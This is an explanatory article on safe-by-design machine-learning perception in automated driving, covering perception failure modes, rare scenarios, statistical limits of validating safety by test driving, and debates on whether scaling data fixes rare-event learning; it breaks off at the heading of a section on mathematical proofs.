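# Safe-by-design machine-learning perception in automated driving, and the limits of verifying it against rare scenarios

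## How a driverless car perceives the road, and what safe by design means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human driver watching. Waymo's robotaxis, which run in several US cities, are the best-known example of vehicles with an ADS. An ADS depends on perception, the part of the system that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road, objects and signals. Perception relies heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. These networks work well on scenes that resemble their training examples but can fail on unfamiliar ones, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Engineers therefore aim to make the car safe by design, which means building it so that an error in perception does not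 end in an injury.

### From the sensors to a planned path

Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 17 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain of software modules that handles such a scene. The sensors record camera images, lidar points and radar returns, and a localisation module compares them with a stored map to find the car's position. Perception then detects something at the edge of the van, classifies it as a pedestrian and estimates where it is, though at first the data may show only a shoulder and a shoe. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next to calculate the pedestrian's speed and heading. The prediction module projects the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, the planner computes a path for the car that avoids it, and the control module converts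 the car's path into brake and steering commands. At 17 mph the car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it travels about three-quarters of a metre for every tenth of a second the chain takes.

Perception passes on far less data than the sensors record. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes its output as a conceptual representation of the facts relevant to driving, which for a pedestrian include pose, extent, motion and activity. The later modules work from that representation, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the planned path may run through her.

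A very similar scene occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A 9-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck her. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car's system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is right, perception worked, but the car detected the child too late to stop from the speed at which it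 was passing the queue.

An ADS can be modular or end-to-end. In a modular design, engineers can test, debug and replace each stage separately, but the stages may fit together badly. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module can do well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning. An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path, so errors in the path are used to adjust every layer at once. Tesla moved its supervised Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024, and Nebot and Berrio Perez interpret early operating experience as a sign that it copes with unusual scenes. However, *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports that two research models had serious safety failures in tests with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden hazards, and that both struggled where a work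 zone changed the lane layout. A pure end-to-end model also lacks a stage at which an engineer can check whether the network detected a pedestrian. Many recent end-to-end models still keep detection, mapping and prediction as internal stages, but train them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a jointly trained model that also outputs explicit objects and road layout, with a separate onboard layer that validates its planned paths.

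### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

A detection network is a function h with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers give it m labelled examples, each an input x (an image, say) with the correct answer y, and adjust the parameters until the average error is small. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, writes this average, the empirical risk, as

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(x_i), y_i)

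where L measures how far the output for example i lies from the correct answer. Nothing in the formula defines a pedestrian. The network picks up whatever patterns in the pixels separate the labelled examples, and where there are no examples its output depends on the built-in tendencies of the model. The average also hides differences in harm. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a group at the supplier Bosch, note that a standard loss function takes no account of the fact that mistaking a person for road surface is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck.

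Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification, which states what the software must do for every permitted input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show how hard it is to write one for "pedestrian". An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair who has lost an arm and whose head is hidden behind another object. Pedestrians are also less than 8 feet tall, but that rule doesn't exclude dustbins. Adding rules reduces these errors without eliminating them, and the rules use words such as "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

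Salay and Czarnecki think a training set cannot serve as the specification, because a specification covers an unlimited number of cases and a training set covers only its own, which may not represent the rest. ISO 26262, the automotive standard for malfunctioning electronics and software, recommends many methods for verifying and testing code. They estimated that only about half of these, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, still apply without a specification. Engineers can, however, state a requirement such as "obstacle within 10 metres" precisely and program its detection from lidar or radar signals. That stricter requirement is enough where the car only has to avoid hitting things, but it doesn't help the prediction module, which has to distinguish a pedestrian, who may step forward, from a bollard.

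### How perception fails

A network can miss the object. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned pedestrian detector joined to a fixed braking rule in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The failures to brake properly included cases with children, who look small in the image, people crossing from left to right, and poor weather. A braking rule of this kind acts only on the detector's output, so even a flawless rule can fail to brake when the detector misses a pedestrian.

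The network can also detect an object but give it the wrong class. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooter riders, who are absent from many data sets and whom a network would generally label as pedestrians. The prediction module would then predict that they will move at walking pace. Position errors are similarly harmful. If a person in the lane is detected half a metre too close to the kerb, the system places them on the pavement. Detections can also flicker between nearly identical video frames, which makes it hard for the tracker to estimate speed.

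Such errors are more serious because the network often does not attach low confidence to them. A typical classifier computes a raw score z_k for each class k on a fixed list and converts the scores into p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). These values always add up to 1, so an object that belongs to no class on the list still has its full "probability" divided among pedestrian, cyclist, car and so on. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading the result as the chance that the network is right. Engineers can recalibrate the values, but the correction degrades on out-of-distribution inputs (sensor data unlike the training data), where a warning would be most useful.

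A perception system can identify every object correctly and still misread the scene. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the right decision is to turn round or take another route even if the lanes beside it are clear. The Santa Monica street raises the same issue, because a car can detect every person and vehicle there and still pass them too fast. In the notice that opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the crash, at school drop-off time.

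Abrecht and colleagues trace errors like these to 14 "safety concerns". A concern, such as a lack of training images of a new road sign, leaves a weakness in the network. When the sign appears, it acts as a triggering condition, and the weakness leads to a wrong output. Whether the car then does something hazardous depends on the rest of the system and on luck. For example, if the network mistakes the new sign for another that also means stop, the car still stops.

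| Source | Safety concerns | Example in the scene with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Driving conditions that resist full specification; incomplete coverage of them by data; change over time | A new type of scooter comes onto the market after training |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; mismatch between development data and the car's own data | The training images contain few wheelchair users |
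| Network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A small change in the light makes the detection vanish |
| Evaluation | Gaps between intended, specified and learned behaviour; metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions for rare cases | The test score weights a distant pedestrian like the one beside the van |

Only the concerns about data and networks are specific to deep learning. The concerns about the open world and evaluation apply to any component of an automated driving system, so a better network would not remove them.

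### Rare scenarios and the unknown hazardous area

Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its makers designed it to drive, such as places, road types, weather, speeds and times of day. An ODD might be the streets of one city in any weather except snow. It limits where the car drives but doesn't list everything that can happen there. A rare scenario is a driving situation so infrequent that training and test data contain few or no examples of it.

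In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety to distinguish several kinds of rare scenario. Some contain a rare object, such as the stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. Others involve a rare event, such as a flood on a street that is normally dry. The most difficult are rare combinations of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, which all appear in any good data set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain the same objects, so the car can distinguish them only by context. Koopman adds that such scenarios form a heavy tail, in which each is unlikely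 but there are so many that together they account for a large share of the risk.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Development is meant to move scenarios between these areas. In the process that *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes, discovering a hazard turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and fixing it makes the scenario known and safe. For example, a test team that finds a detector misses small children beside vans can restage the scene until a modified system brakes.

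Engineers cannot follow this routine in the unknown hazardous area, because they cannot write a test for a scenario that nobody has described or estimate how often it occurs. On the road, such a scenario looks like any other unfamiliar scene until the car does something dangerous. The remaining risk depends on the number, frequency and severity of the scenarios still undiscovered, so counting discoveries is not enough to measure it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude that low risk from unknown scenarios has to be demonstrated through statistical testing.

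### Safe by design

Engineers in other fields have long had to make dangerous things acceptably safe without foreseeing every accident. Varshney draws four general strategies from their practice: remove the hazard, keep a safety margin, make failures safe, and add safety procedures.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship is built to fly without hydrogen. Varshney's equivalent in machine learning is a model that people can interpret, so that they can remove any feature with no causal link to the answer. Perception networks are far from this. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019) considered inherently safe AI so distant that they turned to the other strategies. Carmakers can still remove hazards at the level of the whole car, by excluding dense fog from its operational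 design domain (ODD) or by programming obstacle detection conventionally where that is enough.

Structures are built with a reserve, meaning they can bear more than their planned load. In a car, the obvious reserve is room to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that passes the van at half the speed needs a quarter of the distance. Checkers, which test each planned path against fixed limits, can enforce such reserves. Redundancy, the use of two or more complete channels from sensor to detection, provides another. For the network itself, Mohseni and colleagues treat robustness training as the margin. Varshney expresses the idea mathematically as choosing the model h that minimises the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all conditions θ, where R is the model's risk and R* is the risk of the best model for those conditions. This guards against the worst case instead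 of the average, but only among the conditions that someone thought to include in θ.

A fuse fails safely, and so does a train with a dead man's switch that stops it when the driver collapses. A driverless car needs a monitor that checks during the drive whether perception can be trusted, and a fallback, such as slowing or stopping, for when it can't. The usual trigger for the fallback is an input's closeness to the boundary between two classes. Varshney warns against using this measure for inputs unlike any in training, because the boundary's position there is close to arbitrary and a misclassified input can lie far from it.

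Procedures cover what people do around the machine: audits, training, warnings and, for robotaxis, remote assistance. Koopman regards remote assistants as essential to safety in rare scenarios. They can help only if the software alerts them, but its neural networks tend to be overconfident in these scenarios, so it may not alert them. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That delay can be acceptable when a roadworks sign is confusing, but the car has only about one second to react to the pedestrian behind the van.

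Several kinds of evidence help to judge whether a given car combines these measures well enough. Statistical theory shows how much driving is needed to support a claim about rare events. Mathematical proofs cover every input in a stated set, and controlled experiments measure how often redundant channels fail together and how often monitors miss an error. Engineers use simulation to search for failures before they happen on the road, and fleet crash records, investigations and recalls document failures that have happened. A company combines all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

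## What statistics says about testing and training for rare events

The most direct way to learn how often a driverless car fails is to drive it and count the failures. Nobody has to list the hazardous scenarios first, because ordinary traffic contains both known and unknown ones at their natural frequencies. But this method requires a great deal of driving, because serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive millions of miles without one. Rarity also makes training harder, for reasons beyond the shortage of examples.

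### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car fails with probability p in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below p only if a car with rate p would probably have failed along the way. If testers accept a chance of at most a that such a car slips through, they need

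(1 − p)^n ≤ a, and therefore n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(a) / p

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For the usual 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is 2.996, so the car must drive about 3/p miles without failing. Here, 95% confidence means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100, not that this particular car has a 95% probability of being safe.

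*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula to American roads. In 2013 there were 32,719 road deaths in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The distance would be slightly longer for fatal crashes, which are slightly rarer than deaths because some crashes kill several people. The distances are much shorter for less serious events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

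The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that no one dies during the test. A car as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and about 74% for a car ten times as safe, so even a very good car can fail the test. If one person dies, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

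Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a particular margin is harder still. For this, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ · ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's. The constants z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the two rates appears squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. A car 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, and one 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Their calculation leaves open what a fleet can show after release, and Waymo's cars have by now driven a distance of the order of 275 million miles, though with many versions of the software.

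### From miles to labelled images

Road driving tests the whole car, but testing perception alone requires labelled images, so that testers can check the network's output against the right answers. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many labelled images the zero-failure bound would require. They started from the 2019 death rate on German roads, which was 4.0 per billion kilometres.

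| Step | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Frames per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for statistical confidence, −ln(a) | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Factor for being safer than human drivers | 10 | 100 |
| Factor because perception is only one source of risk | 2 | 10 |
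| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

If each frame took five minutes of work at the German minimum wage of the time, the best case would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP that year.

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that most of the factors in the table are assumptions. If the car only had to match human drivers, the best case would fall to 150 billion frames, and testing for injuries instead of deaths would cut it roughly another hundredfold. They chose not to skip frames with no apparent danger, because cars with driver assistance have had fatal crashes in situations that looked harmless to people. Software could label images more cheaply than people, but the test would be only as reliable as that software. Redundant channels would reduce the number much further if their errors were independent, but the same researchers' experiments contradict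 that assumption.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

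Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, the "reliability growth model". When programmers fix each fault as it appears, the failure rate falls, and the model extrapolates this trend to predict how reliable the program will become. In one experiment, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the aviation target and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

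Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They modelled an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Similarly, the observer must see a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion reaches one half.

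In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report cites neither of these papers. However, the requirement for a car is less extreme than for an airliner. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for an airliner. A large fleet can drive enough hours to test for that rate, but only by carrying passengers before the evidence is complete.

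In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini held that what a test can support depends on the system, the other evidence about it and the money available. They objected to readers who had attributed to them a single fixed limit for all software. They noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are correct.

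### What prior knowledge can save

Before engineers test a car, they have usually reviewed its design, run simulations and perhaps proved properties of some components. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which test results then update. But a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may contain assumptions that nobody can defend, and when the data include few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

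Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger by asking for much less than a full distribution. The engineers state only how confident they are, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than their design goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one is least favourable to the car. For a clean test record, this puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above the limit p that the car has to meet. The distance needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

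n = ln(19 · (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as p and a goal 100 times lower as ε. Engineers who are already 90% confident of reaching the goal need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, but engineers who are only 10% confident need 476 million. Under the formula, a prior reduces the required distance only if θ is above about one half. When θ is 95%, the required distance is zero because the engineers already believed the conclusion before testing.

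Such a strong belief therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Such verification would be reasonable evidence about failures the subsystem can catch, but not about cases where no sensor channel detects a pedestrian.

A single death can also cancel the reduction in required miles. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires about 1.15 billion. The cautious method requires more miles here because it gives full weight to the possibility that the death was due to an unsafe car rather than bad luck.

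The quality of the records matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record each failure of a component but not its type. For a monitor that can order the car to intervene, a failure may be a needless intervention or a missed hazard, and a missed hazard is usually far worse. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously.

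### Why a software update weakens earlier miles

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Robotaxi software changes often, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, and every change in the roads and traffic around the car, could invalidate previous experience. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. It considers reusing older data probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the old and new networks behave differently.

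An update meant to correct a fault can make a car worse. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that most reliability growth models assume perfect repairs, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A programmer can at least inspect a change to a few lines of ordinary code, whereas retraining a network can alter its output on scenes unrelated to the reason for the update.

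Discarding all the earlier miles would also be a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs when those miles are counted. Suppose engineers replace version A, which has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed, with version B. If they are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than A needed because the engineers began testing A with 90% confidence that it met a very strict design goal, while for B they have only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than A.

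At 80% confidence, beyond a certain point, more clean miles for version A increase the distance that version B has to drive. A very long perfect record makes it unlikely that A was unsafe, so the remaining doubt is mostly that A was very safe and the update made it unsafe.

Developers can limit the harm from this uncertainty by releasing a new version in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a few cars at first and adds more as safe operation supports stronger predictions, so fewer people are exposed while the evidence is weakest. But the method takes time, and a company that updates its software every few weeks may replace a version before its cars have driven many miles with it.

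### The heavy tail and the safety ceiling

Besides measuring the failure rate, test driving is meant to find problems so that engineers can fix them. How well this works depends on how the risk is spread across different kinds of scenario.

In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets a surprise it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles on average. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Engineers drive 10 million miles in each city and permanently fix every kind of surprise the first time they see it. In the first city they find practically all the kinds, and the car then averages about 220 million miles between surprises. In the second they make about 1,000 fixes, but 99% of the kinds are still undiscovered, so the average distance between surprises rises only from 10,000 miles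 to about 10,100.

The second city has a heavy tail. Koopman named the problem in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warning that a heavy tail of real-world surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Progress stalls at a ceiling because each repair removes a negligible share of the risk. The ceiling may be lower in practice than in the example, since Koopman has also warned that retraining a network on a known problem sometimes fails to correct it.

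Ordinary software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed the testing of a military-style command and control system as programmers removed its faults. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that caused frequent failures had shown up early. Later faults took longer to find, and removing them improved reliability less.

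At the start of testing, the overall rate of surprises is the same in both imaginary cities, so it cannot tell engineers which of them they are in. The number of surprises that they have seen only once can. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, says that after n miles the rate at which new kinds of surprise will appear is approximately

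N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. For example, if engineers have seen 200 kinds once each in a million miles, they should expect a new kind about every 5,000 miles.

If a kind of surprise has rate λ per mile, the probability of not meeting it in n miles is about e^(−λn), and the probability of meeting it exactly once is about λn · e^(−λn). A kind adds λ to the rate of new surprises only if it hasn't been met yet, so its expected contribution is λ · e^(−λn), which is the probability of meeting it exactly once, divided by n. Adding these contributions over all kinds gives the estimate, which doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

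After 10 million miles in the second city, the engineers would find about 990 kinds that they had seen only once, which correctly predicts a new kind every 10,100 miles. In the first city, they would almost certainly find none. Engineers can therefore use the estimate to tell early on when fixing individual failures will not be enough.

When applied to driving, the Good-Turing estimate depends on how surprises are classified. Someone has to decide whether a child stepping out from behind a van and a child stepping out from behind a bus are one kind of surprise or two, and a coarser classification makes the result look better. The estimate covers only surprises that somebody noticed, so a missed pedestrian who happened to be out of the car's path may never be counted. It also gives a confusing traffic cone the same weight as an undetected child. The zero-failure bound still applies. If no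 kind of surprise appears exactly once in the log, the estimate is zero, but a million miles still cannot show with 95% confidence that new surprises are rarer than about one in 330,000 miles.

### Why rare events are hard to learn

Training data have the same gaps as test records. Koopman compares the problem to learning the payouts of the US Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The sample would have a good chance of containing one $50,000 prize but would probably contain no million-dollar prize and no jackpot, the outcomes that matter most. Koopman estimates that the odds of dying in a car crash per mile driven are about the same as the odds of winning the jackpot with three tickets.

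Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 commentary in *Nature Communications*, that even if developers collect enough data to include many rare examples, the common examples cause a problem in training. A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the network. The gradient from one batch is only a noisy estimate of the gradient for all driving.

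Liu and Feng consider the case in which ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but each one adds noise. They compare the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero. Both are correct on average, but if a fraction ρ of the data is safety-critical, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/ρ times as large. With one critical scene in a million, the usual estimate would require at least a million times as many examples to be equally accurate.

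Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity as −log₁₀(ρ), so that one in a thousand has rarity 3 and one in a million has rarity 6. The variance grows in proportion to 1/ρ. Their proof assumes that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether a scene is critical, which they think is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. Later, ordinary scenes may produce much smaller gradients in a network that handles them well, and the penalty would shrink.

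Liu and Feng argue that the curse of rarity differs from the heavy tail because even a single kind of event is hard to learn if it is rare enough, whatever the shape of the distribution. In perception, they write, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing training data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. A dangerous error may also consist of several wrong frames in a row, which is much rarer than one wrong frame.

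Training only on critical scenes would remove most of the noise, but someone first has to identify them. In an earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn how a crash was avoided. In a crash recording, the seconds before anything went wrong may contain no useful information.

### Mobileye's argument about scaling

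*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) combines rarity and the heavy tail in one calculation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers. They dispute the belief that an end-to-end model trained to imitate human drivers will become safe if it receives enough data.

Many driving situations have several correct answers. A driver behind a slow lorry may overtake or wait, but a recording shows only what one driver did. Even if a network has learned that both choices are equally good, training will still correct it each time, towards overtaking after one recording and towards waiting after the next. These corrections cancel out on average, but they disturb the parameters that the network needs for rare scenes.

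Suppose a rare scene makes up a fraction p of the training examples. After T examples the network has seen it about pT times, and these corrections all point in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT. The corrections from ordinary scenes behave like a random walk, whose distance from its starting point grows as the square root of the number of steps. In a network with d input dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random correction falls on the parameter that matters for the rare scene. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

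pT / √(T/d) = p · √(T · d)

For reliable learning, this must be at least about 1, which requires T ≥ 1/(d · p²). A scene ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data.

The heavy tail comes in when they ask how much data it takes to reduce the total error to ε. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common rare scene falls as i^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. All scenes rarer than the i-th then have a combined probability of about i^(1−β). To bring the error down to ε, the network has to learn scenes with a frequency of about ε^(β/(β−1)), and inserting this for p gives

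T ≥ 1 / (d · ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2, the data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴. For β = 1.25, it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so the error falls only as T^(−0.1). Reducing an error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would then take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data, which is more than any fleet could collect.

The derivation applies to a simple network with one hidden layer. One common scene with two equally correct answers makes up 90% of its data, and a large number of rare scenes share the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that real, deeper networks would do even worse, but offer no proof or experiment. There are also reasons to expect them to do better. In the derivation, the correct answers for the rare scenes can be chosen at random, so learning one scene doesn't help the network with any other. Real scenes are related, and a network that has learned to brake for children behind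 vans has probably learned something about children behind buses.

The noise may also fade during training. In the ideal network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the hidden units that handle rare scenes are off whenever the common scene appears. Training does not adjust a unit while it is off, so once the network gets close to this state, the common scene stops disturbing the units that handle rare ones. The random-walk calculation therefore fits the early part of training better than the end.

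The result is a limit on one training method, though they call it a fundamental information-theoretic limit. In their example, each rare scene has a single fixed answer, so a program that memorised scenes would need to see it only once, which takes about 1/p examples instead of 1/p². This halves the exponent. With β = 1.25, the data requirement would grow as 1/ε⁵, and a hundredfold improvement would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. A tail this heavy therefore makes learning from experience alone extremely slow, even without noise.

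Their empirical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. They attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law", which describes how language models improve with size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a data exponent of 0.28. An exponent of 0.095 does appear in an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula has no separate term for the part of the error that no amount of data can remove. The choice makes an enormous difference:

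| Error falls as T to the power | Basis | Extra data for a hundredfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Classical rate according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 100 times |
| −0.28 | Chinchilla paper, language models | about 14 million times |
| −0.25 | Mobileye's simple network, β = 2 | 100 million times |
| −0.2 | Pure memorisation, β = 1.25 | 10 billion times |
| −0.1 | Mobileye's simple network, β = 1.25 | 10²⁰ times |

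None of these exponents comes from driving data. The language-model figures describe the average error in predicting the next piece of text, not the rate of dangerous mistakes. Nobody has established β for road traffic either, and the difference between β = 2 and β = 1.25 accounts for twelve of the twenty powers of ten.

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It competes with companies that rely on large end-to-end models, and the article ends by directing readers to Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for getting round the problem. That interest is a reason to examine the assumptions that lead to 10²⁰, though not to reject the mathematics, which anyone can check. The corrected factor of 14 million would still be far beyond what a company could achieve by adding more cars, so the narrower claim that collecting more of the same data brings quickly diminishing returns still holds.

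### The case for scale

Supporters of large models can cite *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), in which Waymo researchers trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving data. The models predicted the movements of other road users and planned the car's own path. Their error fell as a power of training compute, much as it does in language models. Larger models also did better in closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions change what happens next. This is good evidence that scale improves driving in general. It is weaker evidence about rare scenes, because ordinary traffic dominates the average error, which can keep falling while performance on the rarest scenes hardly improves.

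*Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng et al., 2024) is more relevant because it looked at separate types of scenario. It used about 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 scenario types, and found that a small amount of extra data for an uncommon type could markedly improve the model's performance on it. This agrees with Mobileye's formula, which implies that choosing data well can help far more than collecting more of it. If the data requirement grows as 1/p², making a scene a thousand times more common in the training set reduces the requirement by a factor of a million.

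Better models may also need fewer examples. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and they see promise in models that first learn about the world from large amounts of text and images. Such a model might recognise a fallen tree on the road even if its driving data contained none. They add that these models still hallucinate, which could make a car brake for an object that does not exist.

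Selecting rare scenes works only if something marks them as worth keeping. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background while a person drives, and the car saves cases where the software's decision differs from the driver's. This can catch scenes that no engineer thought of, although Liu and Feng found no published details of how well it works. It cannot catch a scene in which both the driver and the software miss a child who happens to stay on the pavement.

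## Mathematical proofs about the neural network itself

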